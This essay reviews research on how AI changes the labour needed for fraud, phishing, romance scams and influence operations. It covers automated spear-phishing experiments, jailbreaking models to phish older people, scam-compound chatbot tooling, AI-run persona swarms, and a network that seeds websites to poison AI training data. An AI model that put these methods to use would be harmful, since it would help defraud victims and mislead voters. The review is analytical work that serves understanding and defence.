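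The message required no AI. The fraudsters used the cloned voice to confirm it, and a single convincing call from a respected outsider was apparently enough. Before that call, they had to choose a chairman with the power to move such sums, and work out which executive he would obey and which lawyer he would believe. They also needed foreign accounts that could take tens of millions of euros. A language model could help with much of the research, but Reuters' sources do not describe how the fraudsters did it.

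The third case is the most informative about roles, although the allegations have not been tried. In November 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announced charges against three men accused of taking $129 million from companies around the world. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the method. The group emailed an employee, often in accounting, posing as the chief executive and asking for help with a confidential deal. On a phone or video call, they used AI to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes face. The employee then had to contact a supposed lawyer, another impostor, who gave the payment instructions.

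One defendant, Jacob Soall, mainly played British lawyers and had a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". According to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), the script included language for persuading employees not to discuss the matter with colleagues. Prosecutors say the group used AI to imitate lawyers as well as executives, but an employee has usually never heard the outside lawyer speak, so a confident stranger with a script might have done just as well as a cloned voice. The other two defendants allegedly laundered the money, and one boasted of doing so since 1994. If prosecutors are right, AI disguised the callers, but the group still needed someone to play the lawyers and people who could launder millions of dollars.

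The scheme also failed far more often than it worked. The indictment describes thousands of targeted companies, while prosecutors itemised six victims, who lost $5.3 million each on average. If those six are typical, $129 million would correspond to about 24 successful frauds, or roughly one for every hundred companies at most. This estimate is rough because prosecutors may have listed unusually large or small losses. It suggests that convincing voices did not make companies easy to rob, but that even a low success rate was enough to make the scheme lucrative.

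These cases provide little evidence about novices, because they are all elaborate frauds against rich organisations, where one payment can be worth weeks of preparation to a gang. A fraudulent call to a grandmother takes less skill and preparation, and a person with no experience could probably make one with a consumer voice-cloning service. Investigators seldom examine such frauds in detail, so we know much less about who commits them.

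### Why the loss figures say so little about AI

Official statistics should help here because they include thousands of small frauds as well as a few famous ones. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center gave separate figures for AI for the first time in its annual report on 2025. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, 22,364 of about one million complaints (2.2%) referred to AI, and these accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in losses (4.3%). The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the overall average.

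Most of that money has little to do with cloned voices. Investment scams account for $632 million of it, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and the AI in them may be a fake video advertisement or a chatbot that writes messages. Business email compromise, which includes fake requests from executives, cost $3 billion according to the FBI, but only a little over $30 million of this was linked to AI-written emails or voice cloning. Distress calls in a relative's cloned voice, probably the most publicised kind of voice fraud, cost just over $5 million, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*.

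These numbers could be far too low, and the FBI acknowledges that they may understate the problem. A complaint enters the AI count when it refers to AI, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, so the count usually misses victims who never suspected a clone. Victims are less likely to mention AI when the clone is better. Many victims also report nothing, because they are embarrassed or expect no help.

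Some complaints probably blame AI for calls made by a human. The listeners in Bhatti and colleagues' experiment mistook most of the human recordings for AI, and a person who has just sent money to a stranger has a motive to believe the voice was a perfect copy. A skilled liar on a bad phone line can fool a frightened relative, who then makes the same complaint as someone fooled by a cloned voice.

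The FBI's categories add to the problem, because it sorts its main figures by the story the criminal told. It recorded $797.9 million in losses from government impersonation in 2025, but a caller claiming to be a tax inspector could have been a person, a person with an altered accent or a speech agent. Large cases can also dominate the totals. The theft of about $108 million from Fideuram was more than three times the FBI's 2025 figure for AI-related business email compromise, although it happened in another country and another year.

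Investigators can sometimes seize computers or find the account used to make a clone, and so establish what the victim could not. They do this for very few frauds, and even then the public may learn little. Bot Mutiny notes that the prosecutors' announcement in the $129 million case doesn't name the tools or explain how the imitation worked.

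## How much of the work in phishing and romance scams can AI do?

Written fraud takes little technical skill but a lot of time. A phisher sends messages that trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. A romance scammer spends weeks winning a stranger's affection before asking for money. Both have to find targets, learn something about them and write a convincing first message. The romance scammer must then keep up a long conversation and make a convincing request for money. In both kinds of fraud, someone also has to move the proceeds beyond the victim's reach. AI can already do most of the writing, but criminals still use very large numbers of people.

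### Tailored emails without a writer

A generic phishing email costs almost nothing to send to thousands of people. Spear phishing, which uses details about the recipient, works better but takes research and careful writing. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI could do that work alone. The researchers recruited 101 people at and around universities for what they said was a study of targeted marketing emails, and assigned them at random to four groups. For two of the groups, software built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched the web for information about each person, wrote a profile and composed an email. One of these groups got the emails unchanged, and the other got them after a human had checked them. The third group got an email written by human experts, and the fourth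 got a generic phishing email.

Among people sent the ordinary email, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% for the experts' email, 54% for the fully automated emails and 56% for the automated emails that a human had reviewed. The reviewers spent a few minutes on each message, but the click rate was only two percentage points higher, a difference of less than one person in a group of about 25.

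The tie between AI and the experts is less impressive than it looks, because the experts wrote one email about research opportunities for their whole group, while the AI tailored every message. The participants had also told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, which helped the software find the right person. With groups this small, the true click rate for the automated emails could plausibly be anywhere between 35% and 70%. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same experiment in a journal, so it is not independent confirmation.

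A much larger test gave the human writer a fairer chance. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. They generated the personalised emails with small open-weight models on their own hardware, as an attacker who wanted to avoid notice might. For 100 randomly chosen employees, a researcher with phishing expertise wrote individual emails from the same kind of information. Each email took five minutes of research and two of writing.

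| Type of email | Clicked, Heiding and colleagues (2024) | Clicked, Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | Not tested | 3.7% |
| Written by an expert | 54% (one email for the group) | 24.2% (one email per person) |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by AI, with human review | 56% | Not tested |

People clicked on the emails the expert wrote individually for each person more than twice as often as on the AI's emails. Better models would probably narrow that gap. In a small informal trial, Czybik and colleagues found that ChatGPT produced better profiles than the models they had used. The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all the click rates.

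The AI's lead over generic emails may be smaller than it looks in the table, because the recipients differed. Most people who got a generic email had no public information online. Among the smaller groups who had some, generic emails had click rates between 3.3% and 7.6%. More information about a target didn't help the AI. People with the longest profiles clicked least, and Czybik and colleagues suspect that the models, given so much material, paraphrased it into vaguer emails.

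The human emails varied too much between these experiments for the results to establish a trend. This is true even with an earlier experiment by Heiding's group in 2023, in which GPT-4's emails did much worse than the best human emails (click rates of up to 44%, against up to 79%). A fourth test had no human emails for comparison. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 people clicked. That is enough to worry about, but we don't know how many would have clicked on an email from a human fraudster.

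### What a click costs

The AI emails drew clicks less than half as often as the expert's, but each click cost about 98% less. Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 generating 4,010 emails, or three cents each. One recipient in ten clicked, so each click cost 30 cents. The expert took seven minutes per email, which comes to $4.03 at $34.55 an hour, the average American wage that Heiding and colleagues use in their cost model. With 24.2% of recipients clicking, each click cost nearly $17.

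The saving depends heavily on the wage of the person the AI replaces. At $5.47 an hour, the same model's figure for Russia, each click from a human writer would cost about $2.60. That is nine times the AI's cost per click, compared with 55 times for the American writer.

Whether either writer is worth paying depends on how much a click earns. Heiding and colleagues assume that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment and that the average payment is $136, which makes a click worth $3.20. Under these assumptions, the AI earns a healthy profit, the Russian writer earns a small one, and the American writer would earn more in an ordinary job. Both inputs are uncertain. The 2.35% comes from legitimate online marketing, because nobody has a credible figure for fraud. A click that lets an attacker into a company's network could be worth thousands of times more. An attacker who wants one particular finance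 director would also still prefer a 24% chance to a 10% one.

Someone also has to build the system, which took Heiding and colleagues an estimated 260 hours, worth about $16,000 at a machine-learning engineer's wage. Including that cost and valuing time at Russian wages, an automated campaign broke even at about 10,000 targets, with a range of 2,900 to 54,000 depending on how many clicks turned into payments. This was in 2024, and a coding agent could now do much of the building. The estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money, a more lasting weakness that the group acknowledges.

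### What scam workers do all day

Romance-baiting scams take far more labour than phishing. The scammer builds a friendship or romance by text message over weeks or months, then steers the victim towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where they hold trafficked people and force them to work.

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) asked how much of this operation a language model could take over. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed 145 insiders. Most were low-level scammers, largely trafficking survivors, but 30 had more senior or specialised roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers also reconstructed one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using staffing data and survivors' sketches of the floor plans.

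In that division, 87% of the staff found victims and talked to them. They sent thousands of opening messages, often pretending to have the wrong number, and asked about age, job, family and savings. They dropped anyone who seemed poor or sceptical and sent the rest affectionate messages every day. The remaining 13% managed the operation, maintained the technology, laundered the proceeds and took over each victim when it was time to ask for large sums. K4DM's *Hooked By Hope* (2025) describes a similar division of compound workers into those who find targets, those who win their trust and those who extract the money.

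The syndicates had lowered the skill requirement without AI. New workers got weeks of training and a script to copy and paste from. One survivor posed as a woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, a trade chosen because most men wouldn't ask detailed questions about it. Another had heard that a copy of a fake investment website, with its source code, cost little more than $200.

AI then made the same workers more versatile. The researchers began asking insiders about AI in late 2024, and all 34 they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to polish their messages, translate them into languages they didn't speak, and draft replies from the chat history. Some syndicates were experimenting with software that let one worker answer several victims at once. No one described an AI that handled the whole trust-building stage or the entire scam.

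If AI took over all the work of that 87%, the other 13% could deal with at most 7.7 times as many victims, by the earlier calculation based on remaining labour. The true limit might be higher, because some managers spend their time supervising workers who would no longer be there. It might be much lower if the few people trusted to close a deal are already busy.

Insiders said this had not happened because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to the models. This is an extreme version of the Russian wage example. AI saves a syndicate little when it pays its workers next to nothing, although it does have to house, feed and guard them, and bribe officials to leave the compound alone. Gressel and colleagues expect falling model prices and police raids to push syndicates towards automation.

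### A week of chatting with an AI

To find out whether an AI could do the trust-building, Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers message two partners on WhatsApp for seven days. The volunteers thought the study was about how people form relationships online. They did not know that one partner was a language model, mostly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, inside software that gave it a memory, a life story and a human typing rhythm. The other partner was a university employee with six hours of training. Both partners followed an agenda based on real scammers' playbooks and kept the conversation platonic.

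The volunteers trusted the AI more than the human, according to standard questionnaires (*p* = 0.007), and sent it most of their messages. Several praised it as a good listener. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human persuaded 18% (about four).

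Those numbers are small, and the AI recommended a productivity tool while the human partner recommended a puzzle game, so some people may have found the AI's suggestion more useful. The human partners were also beginners, while a compound worker may have months of practice and a violent supervisor. The volunteers had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, so the experiment skipped the stage at which most strangers stop replying. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than handing over one's savings. I am confident only that an AI could sustain a friendly correspondence for a week at least as well as a lightly trained person, which is most of what the 87% do.

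The deception was easier to undo than the trust scores suggest. When the researchers told the 22 volunteers that one of their partners was an AI, 20 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since volunteers who had become suspicious during the week had mostly accepted the AI's excuses. The result could also mean that a timely warning would help some victims see what they had overlooked.

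Automatic filters are unlikely to provide that warning. The researchers ran 250 artificial romance-baiting conversations, covering everything before the request for money, through three moderation tools from major developers. None of the tools correctly identified any of these conversations, although one flagged nearly 98% of a comparable set of tax scams. The scammer is only being friendly at this stage, so the conversations contain little for a filter to detect.

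### Are the compounds shedding workers?

The available evidence suggests that scam compounds are still recruiting, which we might not expect if AI were replacing their workers. However, nobody publishes a reliable year-to-year count.

Baltic News' *INTERPOL report warns of increasingly sophisticated global financial fraud threat* summarises INTERPOL's March 2026 assessment that scam centres now exist around the world and involve hundreds of thousands of people, many of them trafficked. In a 2025 update, INTERPOL had already described their growth from a regional problem into a global one, citing a centre in Namibia that forced 88 young people to carry out scams. Recruiters once looked mainly for Chinese speakers from nearby countries, but by 2025, according to DW, they were also trafficking people from South America, East Africa and Western Europe. INTERPOL's 2025 update also mentions criminals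 using AI to write fake job advertisements, so AI has been helping syndicates recruit workers as well as carry out scams.

Gressel and colleagues predicted that police pressure would push syndicates towards automation, and raids in Myanmar offer a test. The country's military cleared two of the best-known compounds, KK Park and Shwe Koko, in late 2025. Recruitment and operations then moved increasingly to Cambodia and rural parts of Myanmar, according to the Centre for Information Resilience (2026). The syndicates may also have automated some work, but they evidently still wanted human workers.

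In *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026), Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to a compound in Myanmar, describes his work to the Associated Press. He posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella and chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift, using software built on American AI models, while supervisors with electric batons walked between the desks. Records he smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in at least 17 countries in a single month. No one could write to that many strangers in that many countries by hand, though most of them presumably never got past the first few messages.

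The research organisation C4ADS (2026) examined two sets of tools used by scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines. One translated more than 100 languages and included a chatbot that could help a poorly educated worker pose as an expert. The other managed conversations across 15 messaging platforms, generated automatic replies, and let workers pass victims on to one another. It also used AI to produce reports on the workers' behaviour, probably to check whether they were meeting their quotas. This monitoring suggests that the syndicates still relied on human workers.

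So far, AI appears to have raised each worker's output more than it has reduced the number of workers. A worker who can reach ten times as many victims is worth more to a syndicate, so the syndicate has a reason to acquire more workers as long as there are new victims to find. Working hours have not become shorter either. Fortune (2025) describes labourers sending messages for 12 to 16 hours a day.

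INTERPOL sounds much closer to predicting full automation when it describes AI agents. Rediff's *Interpol Warns of Soaring Financial Fraud Fueled by AI* (2026) quotes its claim that AI agents can "autonomously plan and execute complete fraud campaigns". That may well be true of some frauds, particularly those that end with a single payment. But if INTERPOL means that most fraud now runs without people, the claim is hard to reconcile with its own description of the scam centres. However, an automated gang needs no compound, so investigators who look for compounds could easily miss it.

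### A face for the video call

Many victims eventually want to see the person they have fallen for. Scammers used to make excuses or use a stand-in who resembled the person in the photographs. Face-swapping software now lets almost anyone appear as that person. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, and at least three quarters reported synthetic faces or voices, typically in brief calls to "verify" the persona. Agence France-Presse's *Fake Dubai prince scam* (2026) describes fraudsters using real-time face-swapping to impersonate Dubai's crown prince.

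As in the faked exit interview, a person still has to do the talking. These calls are rare and short, so one good performer can handle them for many colleagues who type the messages. With AI, the job now requires only acting, and people may not be needed for it much longer if software can generate both the face and the conversation.

Some scammers apparently still prefer to use real people rather than AI. *Beautiful Scammers For Hire. Will Travel Too*, a post on the fraud specialist's blog Frank on Fraud, reproduces an advertisement for "Pure European real-life models" who will make video calls, pass identity checks and even meet victims in person. An advertisement is weak evidence, since it doesn't show how many people do this work or whether the seller is honest. But the services make sense, because a victim who has read about deepfakes may insist on meeting in person, which software can't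 do.

### Moving the money

The final payment needs people for different reasons. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that syndicates had their most skilled staff ask for large sums, because a clumsy sentence could waste weeks of work. A language model might learn to make these requests well. Laundering is harder to hand over to AI, because much of what a launderer provides is access to accounts and people.

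Banks only open accounts for people whose identity they accept, so the shortage of money mules that limited the password thieves Herley described can limit other frauds too, however cheaply AI writes the messages. Romance-baiting scammers avoid part of this problem by persuading victims to buy cryptocurrency and send it to them. Someone must still disguise its origin and exchange it for money the syndicate can spend. That person could steal it, so syndicates need people they can trust or punish.

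By a rough calculation, making the AI emails free would reduce the fraudster's total cost by only a quarter. If a click costs 30 cents and 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, the emails cost about $13 per paying victim. If a launderer keeps 30% of the $136 payment, that adds $41, for a total of $54. The 30% is an assumption, but even at 10% the launderer would cost about as much as the emails.

Large syndicates seem able to launder money on an enormous scale. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency passed through scam-linked accounts in four years. Smaller groups can buy the service. According to UNICRI (2026), the United Nations' crime and justice research institute, syndicates sell one another laundering, recruitment, trafficking and fraud software. A newcomer with an AI model therefore doesn't need to know how to launder money, but must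 still find and pay a launderer, who may cheat them.

Banks can also stop a fraud after the victim falls for the message. A retired physician, aged 85, who clicked on one of Heiding and Lermen's emails told them about a recent encounter with a real phishing scam. The scammers had been convincing, but the bank declined the transaction.

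## How many people does a disinformation campaign still need?

Russia's Internet Research Agency, the troll farm that ran PeaceData, had about 600 employees and a budget of around $10 million in 2014, according to press reports collected by Musser (2023) in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, a team of 400 there published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at its peak during the 2016 US election. The content went out through 470 pages, accounts and groups and reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook. A campaign of that size needed people to write like Americans, design images, keep fake accounts active, decide what to post about and report the results to whoever was paying.

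Much of this was low-paid piecework. The agency's job advertisements in 2014 and 2015 offered roughly $3 to $10 an hour, and the agency expected staff who ran Twitter accounts to post five or six times an hour. In 2022 Cyber Front Z, which was apparently linked to the agency, offered a reporter a job with a quota of 200 comments a shift. These quotas are hard to reconcile with 400 people producing 1,000 pieces a week, or 2.5 each. Either the weekly count leaves out most of the short posts or many of the 400 did other work.

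AI took over these jobs at different times. By 2020, operators were using image generators to make faces for fake profiles. In September 2023, a Russian operation began using a language model to rewrite and translate whole articles. By 2026, operators were also using AI for cartoons, promotional videos, reports to their bosses and software to run their accounts. These dates come from documented cases, and earlier uses may have gone unnoticed.

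### What a usable post costs

Musser modelled the step that language models changed first, writing short social media posts. In the model, AI drafts each post and a person approves it, perhaps after a light edit. Let *w* be the hourly wage, *L* the number of posts a person writes by hand in an hour, and α the number of times faster it is to produce and review a draft than to write a post. If generating a draft costs *I* and a share *p* of the drafts are usable, AI is cheaper whenever

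(*w*/(α*L*) + *I*) / *p* < *w*/*L*

The left side is the cost of a draft divided by the share of drafts worth posting, and the right side is the cost of writing a post by hand.

Suppose a propagandist earns $5 an hour and writes ten posts in that time, so each post costs 50 cents. Reviewing an AI-generated draft is five times faster than writing a post, so it costs 10 cents, and generating the draft costs another cent. If half the drafts are usable, each usable post costs 22 cents, which is 56% less than a handwritten one. The two methods cost the same when 22% of drafts are usable, because 11 cents divided by 0.22 is 50 cents.

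Nobody knows the true values, so Musser drew them at random 10,000 times from plausible ranges. Reviewing, for example, ranged from two to ten times faster than writing. On average, AI became worth using once about 25% of its drafts were usable. When 75% were usable, it cut the cost of content by just over two thirds, or about $3 million over ten million posts. The saving levelled off at around 70% for a highly reliable model.

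In the worked example, one person approves 25 usable posts an hour instead of writing ten, so 40 people can do the work of 100 writers. If the campaign also employs 100 people to run accounts and choose targets, its staff falls only from 200 to 140. Musser warns that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing its posts.

The savings are also small for a government. Musser estimated from Twitter's public data that Russian state-linked accounts had posted about five million tweets by the end of 2021. At 30 cents saved per post, AI would have saved $1.5 million in total, while the agency's budget was $10 million in 2014 alone. Twitter's data certainly missed some accounts, but the undercount would have to be very large for writing to be the main expense.

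Models have improved greatly since 2023, and most of their short posts are presumably now usable. Most of the remaining cost is paying a person to read them. If our propagandist stops reading the drafts, the cost per post falls from 11 cents to one cent, and the number of posts no longer depends on the number of staff. Musser thought few operators would do this, except in campaigns meant to distract people, where the quality of each post hardly matters.

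### A fake news site that switched to AI

At least one operation seems to have been less careful than Musser expected. DC Weekly, a website belonging to a Russian influence operation, posed as an American news outlet. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected nearly everything it had published and studied 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied stories word for word from outlets such as RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and replaced the source's name with its own. After that date, it used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite the stories.

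The switch was visible because the model's notes sometimes ended up in the published articles. One was a disclaimer that GPT-3 had generated the text and that it did not necessarily reflect the views of Fox News, the story's source. Others described the slant the operators had asked for, such as a cynical tone towards NATO. A person checking each article would probably have deleted these notes. The notes also show that the AI scored possible source articles for importance, so it was helping with an editor's job as well as a writer's.

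DC Weekly's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level after the switch to AI. Wack and colleagues used the site's busier months as the baseline because it had slowed down shortly before the switch. Topic diversity, measured as entropy, also rose, from 0.29 to 0.45. That figure is an average of scores for individual articles, so strictly it shows how many subjects a typical article touched on. The change in sources is better evidence that the site as a whole became broader. Before AI, DC Weekly could only copy outlets that already shared its politics, but afterwards it could take a story from a mainstream outlet and add the slant, or translate one from Russian.

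Wack and colleagues tested the persuasiveness of twenty articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after it, on 880 American adults. Both sets moved readers towards the article's main claim. The AI-written articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and readers found the website equally credible in both periods.

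AI clearly gave DC Weekly's operators more text, with the politics they wanted, that a search engine could not trace to its source. We can't infer that AI replaced a newsroom, because the site had been stealing its articles and had few writers to replace. The researchers also couldn't see how many people worked there or rule out other changes made at the same time.

Most of these articles were also there only to make the site look like a real newspaper, so that it could carry far fewer, carefully invented stories. One falsely claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. The thousands of rewritten articles may have made that story more believable, but it became influential because well-known people shared it.

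### What operators asked ChatGPT to do

OpenAI's investigators can see what operators type into ChatGPT, so they have an unusual view of how the work is divided. The company published *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) in February, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) in June, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) in August and *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* in October. It rates most operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign has spread beyond its own accounts.

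| Operation and month of report | Main use of ChatGPT | Audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese police "cyber special operations" (February) | Editing status reports | Of 50,000 posts, fewer than 150 drew over 300 shares or comments | None given |
| "No Bell", Russian, aimed at Africa (February) | Articles and social media posts | One page with 3,000 followers, plus articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
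| "Fish Food", linked to the Russian network Rybar (February) | Comments, posts and translation | From 57 to over 150,000 views per tweet | High 3 |
| Two Chinese campaigns on US technology policy (June) | Comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, Russian (August) | Posts promoting a fake institute | Few views, but Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low 3 |
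| "Dark Clark", Russian, aimed at Latin America (October) | Internal reports | News outlets repeated false stories, according to the operators | 5 |

The Rybar case comes close to a natural experiment. An operator generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different accounts. One tweet got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827. The wording varied a little and chance affects what spreads, but OpenAI reasonably concludes that follower numbers mattered more than the text.

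The "No Bell" operation shows how few people the writing can now require. A single ChatGPT account produced long articles and social media posts about several African countries, while a manager sent corrections in Russian. Many of the articles appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a Norwegian doctorate, but OpenAI could not confirm that he exists. In 2020, PeaceData had needed freelance journalists for this kind of work. Someone still had to get the No Bell articles onto real news sites, and whatever success the operation had came from doing so.

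The Chinese police operation involved many people. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit a report claiming that 300 operators were at work in one province, and other documents mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The operators used AI for monitoring, translation and writing. Besides posting, according to the user, they forged a US court document, posed as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident, and filed thousands of complaints to get a critic's account restricted. These claims come from reports written to impress superiors, and OpenAI could confirm only some of them.

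The same user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister, and it refused. About two weeks later the user returned with a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT, as Musser's model would predict. If a freely downloadable language model is 90% as good as a monitored one, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts, because propagandists can switch. The platforms' own enforcement mattered more than the refusal, since the user reported that they removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. The surviving videos OpenAI found on YouTube had at most four views.

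"Dark Clark" was the first operation OpenAI had rated as high as 5, and it relied heavily on people. The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre and recruited staff in Latin America, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published was these employees' own research (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, but according to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI mostly saw them writing reports to an unknown superior. An Iranian operation in the same OpenAI report placed almost 100 articles in real outlets under invented bylines.

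Across these cases, the operations that got furthest used somebody else's audience or credibility. This pattern comes from a handful of campaigns that one company happened to catch, and the company could see only the work done on its own models.

### Could agents build the audience too?

AI might run the accounts as well as write the posts. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect "swarms" of AI agents to do this with minimal human oversight. Each agent would have a persistent identity and remember its earlier conversations. The agents would pursue a shared goal across several platforms, vary their tone and adjust to people's reactions. One operator could run thousands of these personas.

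A swarm of AI-run accounts would replace the account managers as well as the writers. It would also remove a weakness of older bot networks, which platforms detect because many accounts post the same text or post at the same times. The swarm could spend months joining communities and winning followers before it mentioned politics, which would be tedious and expensive to do with human staff. It could also test thousands of messages and keep the ones that worked.

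Sceptics reply that a lack of text never limited propaganda. The Internet Research Agency had hundreds of writers, yet 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of its content on the platform in 2016, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues cite the same finding, but they attribute it partly to the cost and slowness of human staff, which they argue AI would overcome. The two sides therefore disagree about whether more labour can produce an audience.

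To match the 150,000 views of the most successful Rybar tweet, an operator would need about 2,600 accounts that each got 57 views. That is too many for a small team to run by hand, but it is within the range Schroeder and colleagues have in mind. However, even the weakest Rybar account had 827 followers. Many of the new accounts in the Chinese campaigns reached nobody, so thousands of accounts like those would add no views.

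So the swarm would have to earn its followers first and avoid suspension while doing so, which is harder on some platforms than others. Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that produces AI-generated content in bulk, lost 65% of its fake accounts on Bluesky, while X took minimal action, according to researchers quoted in RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. The campaign also emailed its own fakes to hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checkers and asked them to investigate, apparently hoping that a debunking would spread the material, which suggests that it lacked a large audience of its own.

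Operators can also buy an audience. One Facebook page in the "No Bell" operation was called "Farmtown5" before it became "Kenya Watchtower", which suggests the operators acquired it from a supplier. Others hire contractors to run whole campaigns. OpenAI traced some of the work in a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina to a contractor in Pakistan, whose instructions called for 20 posts a day from each fake account. Cheaper writing should bring more such contractors into the market. An investigator at the detection firm Alethea told Axios, in *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), that generative AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for "a lot more firms" to offer these services.

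Schroeder and colleagues separate documented trends from predictions, and the fully autonomous swarm remains a prediction. OpenAI does not describe one in any of its 2026 cases. The closest is one of the Chinese campaigns reported in June, whose operators asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. But a competent swarm would probably run on downloaded models, where OpenAI could not see it, and would be designed to look like a crowd of unrelated people, so its absence from these reports is only weak evidence that nobody has built one.

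I expect swarms to help most where a few hundred views are enough, such as in a small online community or when harassing one journalist. Abuse from 500 convincing fake accounts harms a dissident even if no one else reads it. Changing the outcome of a national election requires a far larger audience.

### The 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections on 3 November 2026 were the first held since AI video and agents became cheap and good. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 worth in the 2024 election cycle. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports these figures and describes some crude fakes, including one of a Senate candidate laughing at a card that read "Death to America".

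The average is over $620,000 per ad, presumably nearly all of it spent on showing the ads to people. AI can make the video almost free to produce, but it doesn't lower the price of airtime. The total is also weak evidence about covert disinformation, since many of these ads came from domestic campaigns and some may have been honest.

US intelligence assessments described new Russian operations aimed at the November midterms, some using AI-generated disinformation, according to New York Times reporting relayed in NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026). *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reports that the three countries were also using chatbots to plan propaganda campaigns abroad, but that as of mid-October it was unclear whether they had used those methods on the midterms. Neither account measures whether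 anyone voted differently. Defences had meanwhile weakened, with the federal government cooperating less with states and industry, according to sources cited in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

A campaign that lacks trusted accounts may be able to spread its claims through AI tools instead. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, an online video falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee James Talarico of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated and had links to Russia. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A voter who would ignore an unknown account might believe the same claim from a familiar search engine.

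Some operators already seem to be publishing for AI systems. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data. Copying articles takes little skill and, with AI, little labour, and the sites need no followers. The potential audience is large. Xinhua cites a survey by a political consultants' foundation in which about 40% of voters had received election information through an AI search summary, although only 1% considered AI their most credible source.

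## What happens when novices try to hack with AI in experiments?

Much of the work in fraud and disinformation depends more on time than on expertise. Hacking is a better test of whether AI can supply a skill the user lacks, because a beginner with unlimited time may still never find a way into a computer. Researchers have therefore had people with little training attack practice systems, some using AI and some not, and compared how far they got.

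An early experiment found no clear benefit. Meta gave 62 of its employees, half of them experts in offensive security, an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with both a search engine and its Llama 3 405B model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), neither experts nor novices did significantly better with the model. Everyone used the model second, so practice from the first hour could only have made it look more helpful. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), which describes the design, counts every participant outside the expert group as a novice. These novices were not complete beginners, because Meta selected volunteers partly for their familiarity with the Linux command line.

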